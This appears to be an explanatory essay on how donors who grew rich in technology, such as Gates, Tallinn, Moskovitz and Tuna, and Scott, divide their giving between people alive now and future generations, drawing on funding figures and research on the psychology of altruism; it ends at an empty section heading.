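# How funders who made their wealth in technology choose between present and future beneficiaries

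## The funders and the choice before them

A technology funder is a person or couple who gives away a fortune made from cryptocurrency or from founding, joining early or investing in technology companies. A handful of these donors pay for most of the private work on threats to humanity's survival. Others, often with far larger fortunes, give almost entirely to people alive today. Technology money suddenly became a large part of American philanthropy. The World Economic Forum's *How tech entrepreneurs are disrupting philanthropy* cites media reports that technology entrepreneurs aged 50 or younger supplied nearly 25% of what the 50 biggest US donors gave in 2014, up from 4% in 2012.

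Bill Gates, who co-founded Microsoft, and Jaan Tallinn both grew rich from software used by hundreds of millions of people. The Gates Foundation (2026) announced in January that it would pay out $9 billion over the year. About 70% of that is for global health, to prevent the deaths of mothers and babies and to work so that the next generation grows up without deadly infectious diseases. Most of the rest goes to schools in the United States and farming in poorer countries.

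Tallinn, an Estonian programmer, co-founded the file-sharing service Kazaa and was a founding engineer of Skype. He then invested in start-ups, including DeepMind, the London AI company that Google later bought. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, traces Tallinn's fear of superhuman AI to that investment. Tallinn later co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University and the Future of Life Institute in Massachusetts. He reports in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* that his donations paid for $51 million of grants that year. He is a much smaller donor than Gates. One estimate that Kahn quotes put Tallinn's fortune at $900 million in 2019, a tenth of what the Gates Foundation now plans to spend in a year.

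An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose Oxford institute Tallinn and Elon Musk helped fund, brought the term into use. The loss must be permanent, so a war that killed a billion people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever remove might qualify even if it killed no one. Technical risk research is the study of how advanced technologies, chiefly AI and engineered pathogens, could cause a catastrophe and how to prevent it.

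Two schools of thought recur among these donors, and newspapers often treat them as one. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money or work does the most good. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Many effective altruists are not longtermists and give to prevent malaria or help farm animals. Peter Singer is a moral philosopher whose writings influence many technology donors. In a November 2026 Associated Press report carried by the Utah broadcaster KSL, he called the new AI fortunes a once-in-a-lifetime chance to reduce extreme poverty and did not mention the long-run future.

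### The main funders

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna fund both present and future beneficiaries. They are the main funders of Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, which has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to global health, animals, AI safety and the effective altruism community. For people alive now, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving and the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, have committed $4.5 billion over three years, including $1 billion in 2026, to programmes recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving is allocating the same amount, $1 billion, to catastrophic risks in 2026.

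MacKenzie Scott, whose wealth is in Amazon shares, gives large unrestricted sums to nonprofits, mostly American ones, and doesn't ask for applications or progress reports (Fortune, 2025). Her giving has barely kept pace with the rise in her shares' value. In *After $26 billion in gifts, MacKenzie Scott is still worth $27 billion*, Lin (2026) reported in November that she had just given another $8 million to a group that supports students in Atlanta.

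| Funder | Source of wealth | Chief beneficiaries | Latest giving figure | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill Gates | Microsoft | People in poorer countries, chiefly through global health; US pupils | $9 billion payout planned for 2026 | January 2026, Gates Foundation |
| Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | Facebook | Both: global health and animals; catastrophic risks | $4.5 billion committed to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026–2028 | November 2026, Reid |
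| Jaan Tallinn | Skype, later start-ups and cryptocurrency | Humanity's long-term survival, chiefly through work on AI risk | $34.1 million in one 2026 grant round | November 2026, Manifund |
| Elon Musk | PayPal, then Tesla and SpaceX | Mixed: space exploration; early gifts to AI-risk institutes | — | — |
| Vitalik Buterin | Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform | Both: existential-risk work; Covid relief in India | — | — |
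| MacKenzie Scott | Amazon | People served by nonprofits, mostly in the US | $7.1 billion announced for 2025; $26.3 billion since 2019 | December 2025, Fortune |
| Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan | Facebook | Biomedical research; education | Pledge of 99% of their Facebook shares | 2015, World Economic Forum |
| Anthropic's seven co-founders | Anthropic, an AI company | Mostly not yet announced | Pledge of 80% of their equity, $112 billion at the flotation price | November 2026, KSL |

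A dash means that the figure is missing, not that the donor gave nothing. The other entries measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the donors. Gates's is a yearly budget, while Tallinn's covers a single round of grants at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), through which he does much of his giving. The value of the Anthropic pledge depends on a share price.

### Foundations, funds and companies

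Legal form accounts for some of this unevenness. American donors mostly use one of three vehicles.

- A private foundation is a charity that usually draws its money from one person or family. The form goes back to industrialists such as Rockefeller and Carnegie. US tax law obliges a foundation to distribute roughly 5% of its assets each year and to publish a return that lists its grants, and it rules out most lobbying.
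- A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. The donor takes the tax deduction when the cash or shares go in and recommends grants from the account later, with no legal deadline. It spares donors the work of running a foundation, and Anthropic has arranged such accounts for its staff.
- A limited liability company is an ordinary business form with no charitable tax exemption. Its owners may invest for profit, pay for political advocacy and keep their accounts private. Zuckerberg and Chan chose it, the World Economic Forum explains, to keep more control and to be free to mix philanthropy, investment and politics.

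A donor can help living people or unborn ones through any of these, but outsiders can check more about some than others. Gates's grants appear in public filings, whereas Scott has no public foundation, and most of what outsiders know about her giving comes from her own website. The public has some claim to know because it bears part of the cost. In *Gilded Giving 2026*, Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2026) estimate that taxpayers cover up to 73 cents of every dollar an ultra-wealthy American gives to charity. They campaign for tighter charity law, and their figure is a maximum, but the subsidy is certainly large.

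### What "present or future" can mean

Choosing between present and future beneficiaries involves three separate questions: whom the donor wants to help, when the harm would occur, and when the donor spends the money. People who discuss these donors tend to treat an answer to one as an answer to all three.

Present beneficiaries are people or animals alive now. Future beneficiaries are people who do not yet exist and whose lives, or chance of living, the donor hopes to improve. Even Gates's giving does not fit entirely into one category. His foundation plans to keep spending until it closes in 2045, and every child under five whom it protects in its final year will have been born after 2039. Strictly speaking, those children are future beneficiaries, but a donor does not need longtermism to care about them, because they will resemble the children the foundation helps today and will receive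 the same vaccines.

Malaria kills people this year, while a catastrophe from AI, if it comes, might come in five years or in a hundred. The donor's guess about that date can change whom the donor expects a gift to help. Suppose a donor cares only about people now alive and expects dangerous AI within ten years. Most of the roughly eight billion people alive today would still be alive when the danger arrived, so a grant that lowered the chance of extinction in that decade by one in a million would save about 8,000 of them in expectation, without counting future generations. If the same donor expected the danger in 150 years, the grant would save none of the people the donor cares about, because they would all have died of other causes by then.

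So a donor's forecast can determine a choice that people usually attribute to the donor's moral theory. Two donors with identical values may fund different things because their forecasts give different dates, and a longtermist and someone with no interest in unborn people may fund the same research team. A grant to an AI safety laboratory is therefore weak evidence that the donor puts future people first. The sum above also depends on the one-in-a-million figure, and nobody has measured how much a given grant lowers the chance of extinction. A donor who doubts that it does so at all will prefer malaria nets whatever the forecast.

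Some gifts are hard to classify as helping present or future people, even when the donor explains them. Between 2018 and 2020 Tallinn gave a London company, Faculty AI, ether and bitcoin worth about $750,000 at the time for research on bias, privacy and opacity in the AI systems then in use, problems that harm people alive now. Tallinn told Kahn that he paid for the work partly because a system that people can inspect "might make it much safer to deploy something that is smarter than us." Coefficient Giving has combined the two aims in another way. It sometimes invests in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies as part of its work on catastrophic risks. In October 2026 it said that by default it donates the resulting shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which would use any proceeds to buy mosquito nets, so that it has no financial stake in firms that its policy grants might affect.

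Funders must also decide when to spend, but spending quickly doesn't show whether they favour present or future beneficiaries. A longtermist may invest the money and wait if they think the dangerous period is far off, but will want to spend at once if they think it has begun. In 2020 Tallinn committed to five years of giving, in amounts that rose with the price of ether, the currency of Buterin's Ethereum. His commitment for 2024 was at least $42 million. Moskovitz and Tuna are also speeding up their giving, for global health as much as for AI. Reid says this is because they expect much more money from other donors in the coming years and want good programmes to be ready for it.

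### How much money is at stake

The most recent usable estimate of philanthropic spending on AI safety comes from Manifund, a platform for public grantmaking, and runs to 1 November 2026. Manifund compiled it funder by funder from public grant databases, announcements, job advertisements and some private communication. For funders that support several causes, it tried to count only the AI safety part. Its entries add up to about $566 million for 2025 and about $1.85 billion for 2026.

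The 2025 total is the more reliable of the two because it rests mostly on grants that funders have published. It counts some money twice, when one funder on the list gives to another, although Manifund thinks the effect is small. Coefficient Giving's $409 million includes $85 million from a fund for catastrophic risks in general. Its own count of what it committed to technical AI safety, security and building up the field was $351 million, and using that figure lowers the total to roughly $508 million. The estimate mostly excludes work on pandemics and nuclear war, so spending on existential risk as a whole was higher.

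The 2026 total of $1.85 billion consists largely of money that funders intend to give. It includes $200 million for Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, based on a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. It also includes $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, which by November had published no list of the grants concerned. The largest entry is $1 billion for Coefficient Giving, whose public lists in the autumn showed about $287 million of grants for the year in the two relevant funds. Three big grants missing from those lists would add about $240 million: $160 million to an organisation called Resolution, at least $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, and $10 million for a new institute under the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. Nearly half of the $1 billion remains untraced. Coefficient Giving often publishes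 grants months late, so the gap does not mean the money won't be given, but it is safer to treat $1.85 billion as an upper limit than as a forecast.

These sums are small compared with spending on global health. The Gates Foundation's planned $9 billion is about sixteen times the 2025 total and five times the one for 2026. In January its board capped running costs (salaries, travel and buildings) at $1.25 billion a year, more than double what all the funders on Manifund's list gave to AI safety in 2025. Manifund's database, Trace, listed $3.5 billion of AI safety funding by November 2026, with dated grants back to 2007. The Gates Foundation will pay out as much in under five months. Manifund warns that some entries in Trace are its own best guesses and that AI software assigned most of the cause labels, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

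Most of the money for AI safety also comes from a few people. In 2025 Coefficient Giving accounted for 72% of it. Another 6% came through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Tallinn was the only funder of SFF's grant round that year, according to its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). About 78% of the year's giving therefore depended mainly on the decisions of Moskovitz, Tuna and Tallinn.

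## Why evolved heuristics favour present and visible recipients

When three people decide most of a year's giving to AI safety, nearly every other wealthy donor has chosen something else. One explanation is that human generosity developed in small bands whose members knew each other, where helping a distant or unborn stranger brought the helper nothing. An evolved heuristic is a quick rule of feeling or judgment, shaped by genetic or cultural selection, that guides whom people help. Such rules act before any calculation, so a crying child moves far more people than a table of mortality figures does.

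### When helping pays the helper

An animal that gives food or effort to others should, other things being equal, leave fewer offspring than one that keeps everything for itself. Generosity still exists, so something must offset this loss. *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019) lists five mechanisms from the work of the biologist Martin Nowak: kin selection, group selection, direct reciprocity, indirect reciprocity and network reciprocity. Explanations of charity rely mostly on kin selection and on direct and indirect reciprocity.

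Kin selection works through shared genes. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that a gene for helping spreads when

rb > c

Here c is the cost to the helper and b the benefit to the recipient, both measured in surviving offspring. Relatedness, r, is how far the recipient's chance of carrying the same gene exceeds the population average, on a scale where an identical twin scores 1, a full sibling 1/2 and a first cousin 1/8. Natural selection therefore favours an act that leaves the helper with one fewer child if it gives a full sibling more than two extra children or a first cousin more than eight. For a stranger r is about zero, so no benefit is large enough. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* traces parents' love for their children, and their preference for those children over foreigners, to this mechanism.

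Evolved indifference to distant descendants is harder to explain than indifference to strangers. Suppose a woman and everyone descended from her raise two children each. She has two children related to her by 1/2, four grandchildren by 1/4 and eight great-grandchildren by 1/8. Their number doubles as their relatedness halves, so each generation counts for as much in total as the one before, and Hamilton's rule does not discount the future. *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind* (Schubert and Caviola, 2024) argues that people did not evolve much concern for remote descendants because their ancestors could influence only the near future. A gift that lowers the risk of extinction also protects the descendants of people who gave nothing. A gene for that kind of generosity would use up its carriers' resources without giving them an advantage over anyone else, so selection would remove it.

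Direct reciprocity extends help beyond the family. One person helps another who may return the favour, and stops helping if they don't. In the simplest models this is advantageous when wb > c, where b is the benefit to the recipient, c is the loss to the helper, and w is the chance that the two will meet again. If the benefit is three times the loss, w must exceed one in three. A donor who dies in 2080 will never meet anyone born in 2150, so w is zero.

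In indirect reciprocity, the reward comes from third parties. A villager who shares food gains a good reputation, and people who hear of it become more willing to help her. The condition is now qb > c, where q is the chance that others know her reputation. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), in which AI models play a game of giving, explains that reputation requires others to be able to observe the act and pass on accurate reports of it. In a large population, people are less likely to know a new partner's reputation, so the condition is harder to meet.

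This arrangement doesn't require the recipient to repay anyone, so in principle it could cover unborn people. A donor's friends could admire her for protecting the people of 2150, but they can't check whether she did, because nobody born in 2150 can vouch today for a grant from 2026. A patient living now can tell the neighbours about the clinic that cured him.

| Recipient | Relatedness to the giver | Can repay the giver | Can show others that the gift worked |
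|---|---|---|---|
| Brother or sister | 1/2 | Yes | Yes |
| Neighbour | Usually near zero | Yes | Yes |
| Child abroad who sleeps under a donated mosquito net | Near zero | Hardly ever | Partly, through surveys that count nets and deaths |
| Stranger born in 2150 | Near zero | No | No |

Evolved heuristics favour a child in Malawi almost as little as a stranger in 2150. The evolutionary account therefore predicts that donors will also neglect Gates's main beneficiaries, and most American donors do. Only about one US charitable dollar in ten goes to other countries, according to Schubert and Caviola. On this account, malaria nets differ from AI safety mainly because the nets can be counted. The account is much better at explaining why an American gives to the local school than why Gates and Tallinn chose different causes.

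Some human kindness falls outside all three conditions. *Norms and the Flexibility of Moral Action* notes that many species spend valuable resources on unrelated others. In the experiments reported in *Altruistic responses to the most vulnerable involve sensorimotor processes*, people gave more to charities for newborns than to charities for adults, although newborns can neither cooperate nor reciprocate. They also gave less to adults who would die without rescue than to children who needed long-term care. The proposed explanation is that other people's babies also trigger an ancient urge to care for helpless infants. A theory based only on repayment can't explain this giving. But the urge offers little help to anyone raising money for people not yet born, since newborns are highly visible recipients.

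Group selection, in which groups whose members help each other outreproduce other groups, might favour the future more directly. A band that left game and water for its grandchildren could have outlasted one that used everything up. Biologists dispute how much group selection happened. Nowak has argued that altruism can evolve from the way a population occupies its territory, even without kinship. *How does altruism evolve?* (2020), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, says he is wrong and cites an analysis by Kay, Keller and Lehmann. *Explaining human altruism* (2020) instead defends cultural group selection, in which groups compete through the customs they hand down. If customs explain much of human altruism, concern for later generations should vary between societies and could change faster than genes do.

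### Donors respond to what others reward

Burum, Nowak and Hoffman (2020), in *An evolutionary explanation for ineffective altruism*, use reputation to explain why people give billions to charity but take little interest in what the money achieves. People give partly because others think well of givers, even when the giver isn't seeking that reward. Others can reward only what they can see and agree about. They can easily see whether someone gave, but they can't easily see how much good the gift did, and they may well disagree about it. A donor who spends a month comparing charities therefore earns no more esteem than one who writes a cheque to the first charity that calls. Over time, through genes or culture, people come to sincerely want to give without caring much about how effective their giving is.

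Five experiments tested predictions of this theory. Two of them compared gifts to strangers with money that helped the participants themselves or their families. *Effective duty* (Crampton, 2020) describes how the experimenters multiplied the money that participants saved or gave away, so that each dollar did more good. People responded to the multiplier when the money went into their own savings or to a relative, but their gifts to charities and strangers stayed about the same whatever the multiplier.

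The participants managed the arithmetic well enough when they or their relatives stood to gain. This counts against a rival explanation, that large numbers confuse people or leave them unmoved, because people confused by multiplication would be expected to mishandle their own savings too.

The remaining experiments studied the people who reward donors. These people did not reward them more for effective gifts, and also ignored other behaviour that is hard to observe, including the amount of the gift.

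The result on amounts fits poorly with other work. Schubert and Caviola, drawing on a review by Berman and Silver, say that people judge donors by how much they sacrifice. In *The Sacrifice Halo*, Nemirow (2022) proposes that givers want esteem and that esteem depends on the giver's sacrifice as well as the benefit, perhaps because sacrifice is credible evidence of generosity. Both views imply that donors get too little praise for good results. They differ over whether a bigger gift earns more praise. The answer may depend on the setting, since newspapers report the size of a billionaire's gift but not what an office worker puts in a collecting tin.

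A simpler reading of the savings and family experiments is that people care more about themselves and their relatives than about strangers, and take more trouble over what they care about. Someone who gives to strangers for the pleasure of giving gets that pleasure at any multiplier. Burum and colleagues could reply that they are trying to explain this pleasure, and that it doesn't depend on results because nobody ever rewarded results. Their evidence is consistent with that reply but doesn't establish it, because experiments that show what a disposition responds to in living people can't show how it evolved.

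Surveys by Berman and colleagues, which Schubert and Caviola describe, give better support to the claim about social rewards. Participants learned that independent evaluators rated arthritis research the most effective of three kinds of medical research and cancer research the least. Most said they would give to cancer research anyway, and most thought another donor should too. But most said the president of a medical research centre should fund arthritis research. People evidently understand the case for effectiveness but don't expect donors to act on it. They might hold a billionaire with a professional staff to either standard.

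Ignorance accounts for some of the indifference. Laypeople surveyed by Schubert, Caviola and their colleagues guessed that the best charities for the global poor save 1.5 to 2 times as many lives per dollar as the average one, whereas the average expert estimate was 100 times. In a follow-up, participants divided $100 between a highly effective charity and an average one. Of those who had not heard the experts' figure, 37% gave everything to the effective charity, compared with 56% of those who had. Nearly half of the informed group therefore still gave something to the average charity. Personal attachment has a stronger effect. The Harvard Gazette's *Nudging donors toward more effective giving* (2023) reports an experiment in which 82% of a control group chose their favourite charity over a highly effective one, despite being shown evidence of the latter's cost-effectiveness.

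Effective giving can make people think less of a donor. In one study that Schubert and Caviola cite, people found donors who relied on cost-effectiveness estimates less warm and less trustworthy than donors who followed their feelings. Other studies found that people may think worse of someone who puts distant strangers before those close by. Observers have both reasons to disapprove of a donor who passes over a local hospital because an estimate favours people in the 22nd century.

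In a 2022 review, Jaeger and van Vugt trace many such findings to three motives that probably helped our ancestors survive: parochialism, status and conformity. Parochialism, the preference for one's own group, appears in an experiment by Schubert, Caviola and colleagues in which many American participants chose to help sick people in their own community rather than in India, even after learning that the Indian charity was more effective. Status leads donors towards gifts that others will notice and admire, and conformity leads them to causes that the people around them already support.

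Parochialism consistently favours present recipients, but what status and conformity favour depends on the donor's social circle. In a town where every prominent family endows the opera, both motives favour giving to the opera. Among people who regard AI as the main danger of the century, they would favour giving to AI safety. Jaeger and van Vugt's framework therefore predicts neglect of the future in most social circles and could predict the opposite in a few.

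### One face and large numbers

In 1987 a girl known as Baby Jessica fell down a well in Texas, and the public sent more than $700,000. Psychologists describe such responses as the identifiable-victim effect, the tendency to give more to one particular person than to a larger number known only as a statistic. If the effect is real and strong, it puts future beneficiaries at a large disadvantage, because charities cannot show donors a particular person who does not yet exist.

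Small, Loewenstein and Slovic ran the best-known test in 2007. They paid participants $5 to complete a short survey on technology habits and then asked them for a donation, according to The Decision Lab's *How priming affected donation amounts by 96%*. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.14. People who read both gave $1.43, so the statistics seem to have weakened the appeal of Rokia's story.

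Later research has found a smaller effect. A 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley found an average correlation of only about 0.05, so showing people an identifiable victim explained roughly a quarter of one per cent of the variation in how much they helped. Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated parts of the 2007 study in 2023 and found no effect. Their participants made hypothetical gifts, whereas Small and her colleagues used real money, so the failed replication isn't decisive, but it is one of several. Schubert and Caviola warn that the effect needs better research, even though it would support their own argument. An explanation of why donors neglect the future shouldn't rely heavily on it.

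Where the effect does appear, it may reflect a belief about what a gift can accomplish. In four experiments, *Saving the Masses* (2019) found that people think a gift to one person will do more than a gift to several. When the experimenters strengthened participants' sense that their money would make a difference, gifts to groups rose and could exceed gifts to individuals. In one of these experiments, described in NYU Stern's *Research Highlights*, people could give part of a $1 payment to one child with cancer or to a group of eight. If this explanation is right, donors avoid large problems because their own contribution seems too small to matter. Evidence that a gift works could overcome that, but such evidence is scarce for existential risk.

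The evidence for insensitivity to numbers, or scope neglect, is broader. Desvousges and colleagues (1993) asked separate groups how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000, so a hundredfold increase in the number of birds raised the average by a tenth. Kahneman and Knetsch similarly found that Canadians would pay only a little more to clean every polluted lake in Ontario than to clean those in one region.

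Proportions affect people more than totals do. *Pseudoinefficacy* describes an experiment in which clean water would save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp, whatever the camp's size. People were less willing to send the water to a camp of 250,000 than to one of 11,000. Those lives were about 41% of the smaller camp's residents but less than 2% of the larger camp's. *Quantitative biases (the 'distorted altruist')* summarises a related experiment in which people set the minimum number of lives that a medical treatment must save to deserve a fixed sum. They set a much higher minimum when the disease threatened more people. The summary notes a weakness in this experiment, which is that the participants were students answering hypothetical questions.

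Existential risk is close to the worst case for people who judge a grant by the proportion of those at risk it would save. The hypothetical one-in-a-million grant would save 8,000 people in expectation, enough to fill a small town, but only 0.0001% of everyone at risk. The donor would also never learn which people the grant saved, or whether it saved any.

Disaster relief offers a rough real-world example of scope neglect. In 2010, an earthquake in Haiti affected about three million people and floods in Pakistan affected about 20 million, according to figures that Schubert and Caviola quote. Donors gave $3.1 billion for Haiti and $2.1 billion for Pakistan, roughly ten times as much per person affected in Haiti. But the earthquake killed many more people than the floods did, so scope neglect explains at most part of the difference.

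People pay more attention to numbers when they can compare options side by side. A person who sees only the 20,000 birds can't tell whether that is a lot, so she judges by the kind of harm and the kind of victim. Most appeals reach donors one at a time. A funder who works through a list of grant proposals routinely compares options, and so should be less prone to overlooking numbers than a donor approached at the door.

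### How people judge extinction and future generations

Experiments on lakes and refugee camps concern people or places that exist now, and fewer studies deal directly with the future. In one, Geiser, Caviola and Lewis asked people whether they would give $100 to a charity that worked on global poverty and health or to one that worked to prevent pandemics, climate change and nuclear war. Schubert and Caviola report that 65.5% chose the first charity and 34.5% chose the second. Other participants first imagined a person living 200 years from now and said how that person would want people today to give. Of this group, 47.5% chose the second charity.

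Pandemics and nuclear war threaten both present and future people, so the choice doesn't cleanly separate the two groups. Someone devoted to future generations might also have picked the first charity because she doubted the second could do much about nuclear war.

A thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit provides a cleaner test. He described three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people now alive, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He asked whether the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. With eight billion people alive, the first difference is 7.92 billion immediate deaths and the second is 80 million. Parfit still thought the second difference was greater, because survivors could rebuild, while extinction would also prevent all later generations. He predicted that most people would disagree.

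Schubert, Caviola and their colleague Nadira Faber tested that prediction in 2019, using a war that killed 80% of people instead of 99%. In two online studies, around 80% of participants judged the difference between peace and this war to be greater than the difference between this war and extinction, as Parfit had expected. Another group read the same scenarios with an added line telling them to remember the long-term consequences. In that group, 50% of participants in one study and 39% in the other judged the difference between this war and extinction to be greater.

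A one-sentence reminder changed many people's answers, which suggests that they hadn't thought about future generations, rather than that they had considered them and judged them unimportant. Some may also have taken the reminder as a hint about the answer the experimenters wanted. At least half of the participants in each study kept to the majority view even when shown the long-term consequences, so inattention can't be the only cause.

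People's neglect of the future probably doesn't come from a considered theory about who counts. Some philosophers see nothing good in creating new people, however happy they would be, and people who shared that view might set extinction aside. But when Caviola and other colleagues asked laypeople whether adding new happy people would make the world morally better, the laypeople said on average that it would.

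A more likely cause is that people cannot see future recipients. Television and the internet may have increased concern for distant strangers by showing people foreign famines, but they cannot show the people of 2150. Impatience adds to the problem. People prefer a smaller sum now to a slightly larger one later, and many voters take the same attitude to public spending and the climate. In some of these cases they would enjoy the later benefit themselves, whereas they would not live to enjoy a benefit to the 22nd century.

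Research has also begun to separate the qualities a donor to the future would need. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (2026) distinguishes impartial concern for others across social, spatial and temporal distance from a focus on doing the most good for the greatest number. Schubert and Caviola make a similar distinction and find that only a few people score high on both. A donor may care about people everywhere without ever asking what a dollar buys, or compare costs carefully but only among charities in her own city. Giving to reduce existential risk on longtermist grounds takes both qualities, so it should be rarer than either.

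### Whether the heuristics mislead

Explaining why people favour the living doesn't show that they are wrong to do so. People probably evolved to fear heights, for example, and that fear is reasonable because cliffs are dangerous. To show that a heuristic leads to bad choices, a critic needs a standard other than its origin.

People reject insensitivity to numbers when they see it plainly. Dickert and colleagues showed participants two ways of allocating aid, one in which aid rose in proportion to the number of victims and one in which each further victim added less. Schubert and Caviola report that a huge majority preferred the first. Someone who endorses that rule but offers the same sum for 2,000 birds as for 20,000 has made a mistake by her own standards.

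The same test is much less conclusive about the preference for present people. When participants imagined life in 200 years, the share choosing the charity that worked on the future rose by 13 percentage points, but a small majority still chose the other charity. Results for spatial distance are similar. Americans became more willing to fund an effective charity in India when they chose as if they didn't know who they would turn out to be. Reflection narrowed the gap between near and distant people in these experiments, but most participants still didn't treat them alike. The experiments don't show what effect more reflection would have.

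Evolutionary explanations can also cast doubt on impartiality. *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs* (Cofnas, 2020) devotes a chapter to a possible debunking explanation of universal benevolence. A longtermist who dismisses partiality as a relic of life in small bands faces the reply that concern for all humanity has a history too, perhaps as a custom that helped large societies hold together. If such origins discredit both feelings, the choice between them has to be settled by moral argument.

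A preference for visible recipients may serve a donor who cares only about results. Patients complain when a clinic runs out of medicine, and villagers can report that a new well has dried up, so the donor can correct a mistake within months. Future people can't give this feedback, so a donor may fund useless work on their behalf for decades. Favouring recipients who can respond is partly a way of favouring projects that can be checked, which isn't irrational even if the preference has an evolutionary origin.

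The experiments are a weak basis for conclusions about billionaires. Participants divided $1 or $5, or said what they would do with a hypothetical $100. Someone who gives 50 cents to a child with cancer has little reason to spend an afternoon on research, because the afternoon is worth more than the gift. For a donor giving $50 million, research costs little by comparison, and the donor can hire people to do it.

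Some common motives lead people to provide for the future. Parents save for children and grandchildren, and landowners plant oaks that they will never see full-grown. Donors put their names on universities and museums, and founders of perpetual foundations expect to help people born long after they die. Concern for descendants could evolve wherever people can affect them, because descendants share some of their ancestors' genes. These motives have limits as reasons to fund work on existential risk. A family trust benefits one family and a named building advertises its donor, whereas preventing a catastrophe leaves nothing to name after the donor. An appeal to legacy might still persuade donors who are unmoved by arguments about trillions of possible lives.

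People can also reason their way past a heuristic. *Explaining human altruism* argues that people are often more altruistic than they evolved to be, and that scientists often overlook the important role of conscious reasoning in this. In *The Many Obstacles to Effective Giving*, Caviola, Schubert and Nemirow (2020) compared ordinary donors with effective altruists. The effective altruists overwhelmingly chose the most effective option and had none of the misconceptions common among ordinary donors. They may have learned to give this way, or the movement may attract people who already did. In either case, not everyone shares most donors' tendency to favour present and visible recipients, but only evidence about technology founders can show whether they are among the exceptions.

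## Whether technology founders give differently from other donors

Researchers know more about technology founders' politics than about their giving. For *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018) drew a random sample of founders and chief executives from Crunchbase, a database of people in the technology industry. They approached 4,245 of them in February 2017, and 691 (16%) replied. They excluded 88 who were neither US citizens nor residents and compared the rest with 1,152 political donors and 1,636 members of the public. Most of the founders were millionaires, but probably few were nearly as rich as Gates or Moskovitz.

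The founders were more internationally minded than most Americans, and only donors to the Democratic Party were more so. About 44% of founders said that trade policy should put the wellbeing of people abroad first, 53% disagreed that the country should pay less attention to problems overseas, and 56% wanted more immigration. These views might make founders more willing than the average donor to buy mosquito nets for Malawi, but they don't obviously make anyone more willing to help people born in 2150. The survey didn't cover charity or future generations.

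The founders' economic views set them apart. About 60% wanted the government to tax the wealthy for social programmes but not to regulate business tightly, compared with 35% of Democratic donors and 21% of Republican ones. They also preferred privately run programmes to government ones and tended to doubt that the government does a good job of helping the poor. A wealthy person with these views has a reason to set up a foundation, but the views don't determine what it should fund.

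A career in technology may not have caused any of this, since many founders probably held these views before they started a company. Broockman and colleagues put the same questions to undergraduates at Stanford, the university that produces the most technology founders. Among computer science students, 57% chose low regulation with high taxes on the wealthy, compared with 39% of biology students. Some founders may have since dropped these views. Fortune (2025) reported that technology bosses had swung to the right, although almost seven in ten Silicon Valley voters had voted against Donald Trump.

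### What the richest founders write

Brockmann, Drews and Torpey (2021), in *A class for itself?*, studied much richer people. They approached everyone on Forbes's 2017 list of the 100 richest people in technology and got one interview. So they instead counted words in nearly 50,000 tweets from 30 of these people, the mission statements of 60 of their foundations, and 17 of their letters to the Giving Pledge. Gates, his then wife Melinda and the investor Warren Buffett started the Pledge in 2010 to persuade billionaires to give away at least half their wealth. Signatories usually explain their decision in a public letter.

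The technology elite tweeted about merit twice as often as a random sample of American users, and wrote about the future more often and more cheerfully. But what they wrote about the future was largely about technology companies and entrepreneurs, so it is poor evidence of concern for future people. In their foundations' mission statements, the most common words after "foundation" were "education" and "research". The oldest group, who made their money in hardware, used "research" most. The middle group, who made theirs in software, used "school" most, and the youngest, who made theirs on the internet, used "can" most.

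Whether these donors differ from other rich donors is less clear, and the paper contradicts itself. According to its abstract, the technology elite promise to make the world a better place no more than other very wealthy people do, but according to its discussion, their letters express a more expansive and positive vision of philanthropy. Seventeen letters are too few to settle the matter, and counting words doesn't distinguish promises from platitudes.

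Larger studies of the Pledge suggest that technology founders give in similar ways to other signatories. *How Billionaires Explain Their Philanthropy* (Schmitz, Mitchell and McCollim, 2021) analysed letters from 187 of the 209 signatories, of whom 48 had made their money in technology. Education and health were by far the most common causes. The writers mostly said they gave because they wanted to make a difference or were grateful, and only 15 letters mentioned leaving a legacy. HistPhil's *Philanthropy in the News* (2021) found the same two leading causes in a slightly larger set of letters, and found that the technology billionaires were younger and wealthier than the other signatories.

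The businesslike tone that people associate with Silicon Valley is common among signatories of the Giving Pledge in general. Brookings' *Technological Innovators Are Changing Philanthropy* summarises a study of the Pledge when it had 127 signatories, 23 of them from technology. Signatories wrote mostly about the changes they wanted to bring about, and often sounded as if they were planning a business. Self-made billionaires were more likely to sign than heirs. Most large technology fortunes are new, so some of what looks like the influence of technology may just come from having earned the money oneself.

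On this evidence, the typical technology donor pays for schools, universities and medicine, as Andrew Carnegie recommended in 1889. But people who know the existential-risk funders have suggested several ways a technology career might lead a donor to choose future beneficiaries.

### Looking for bugs in an argument

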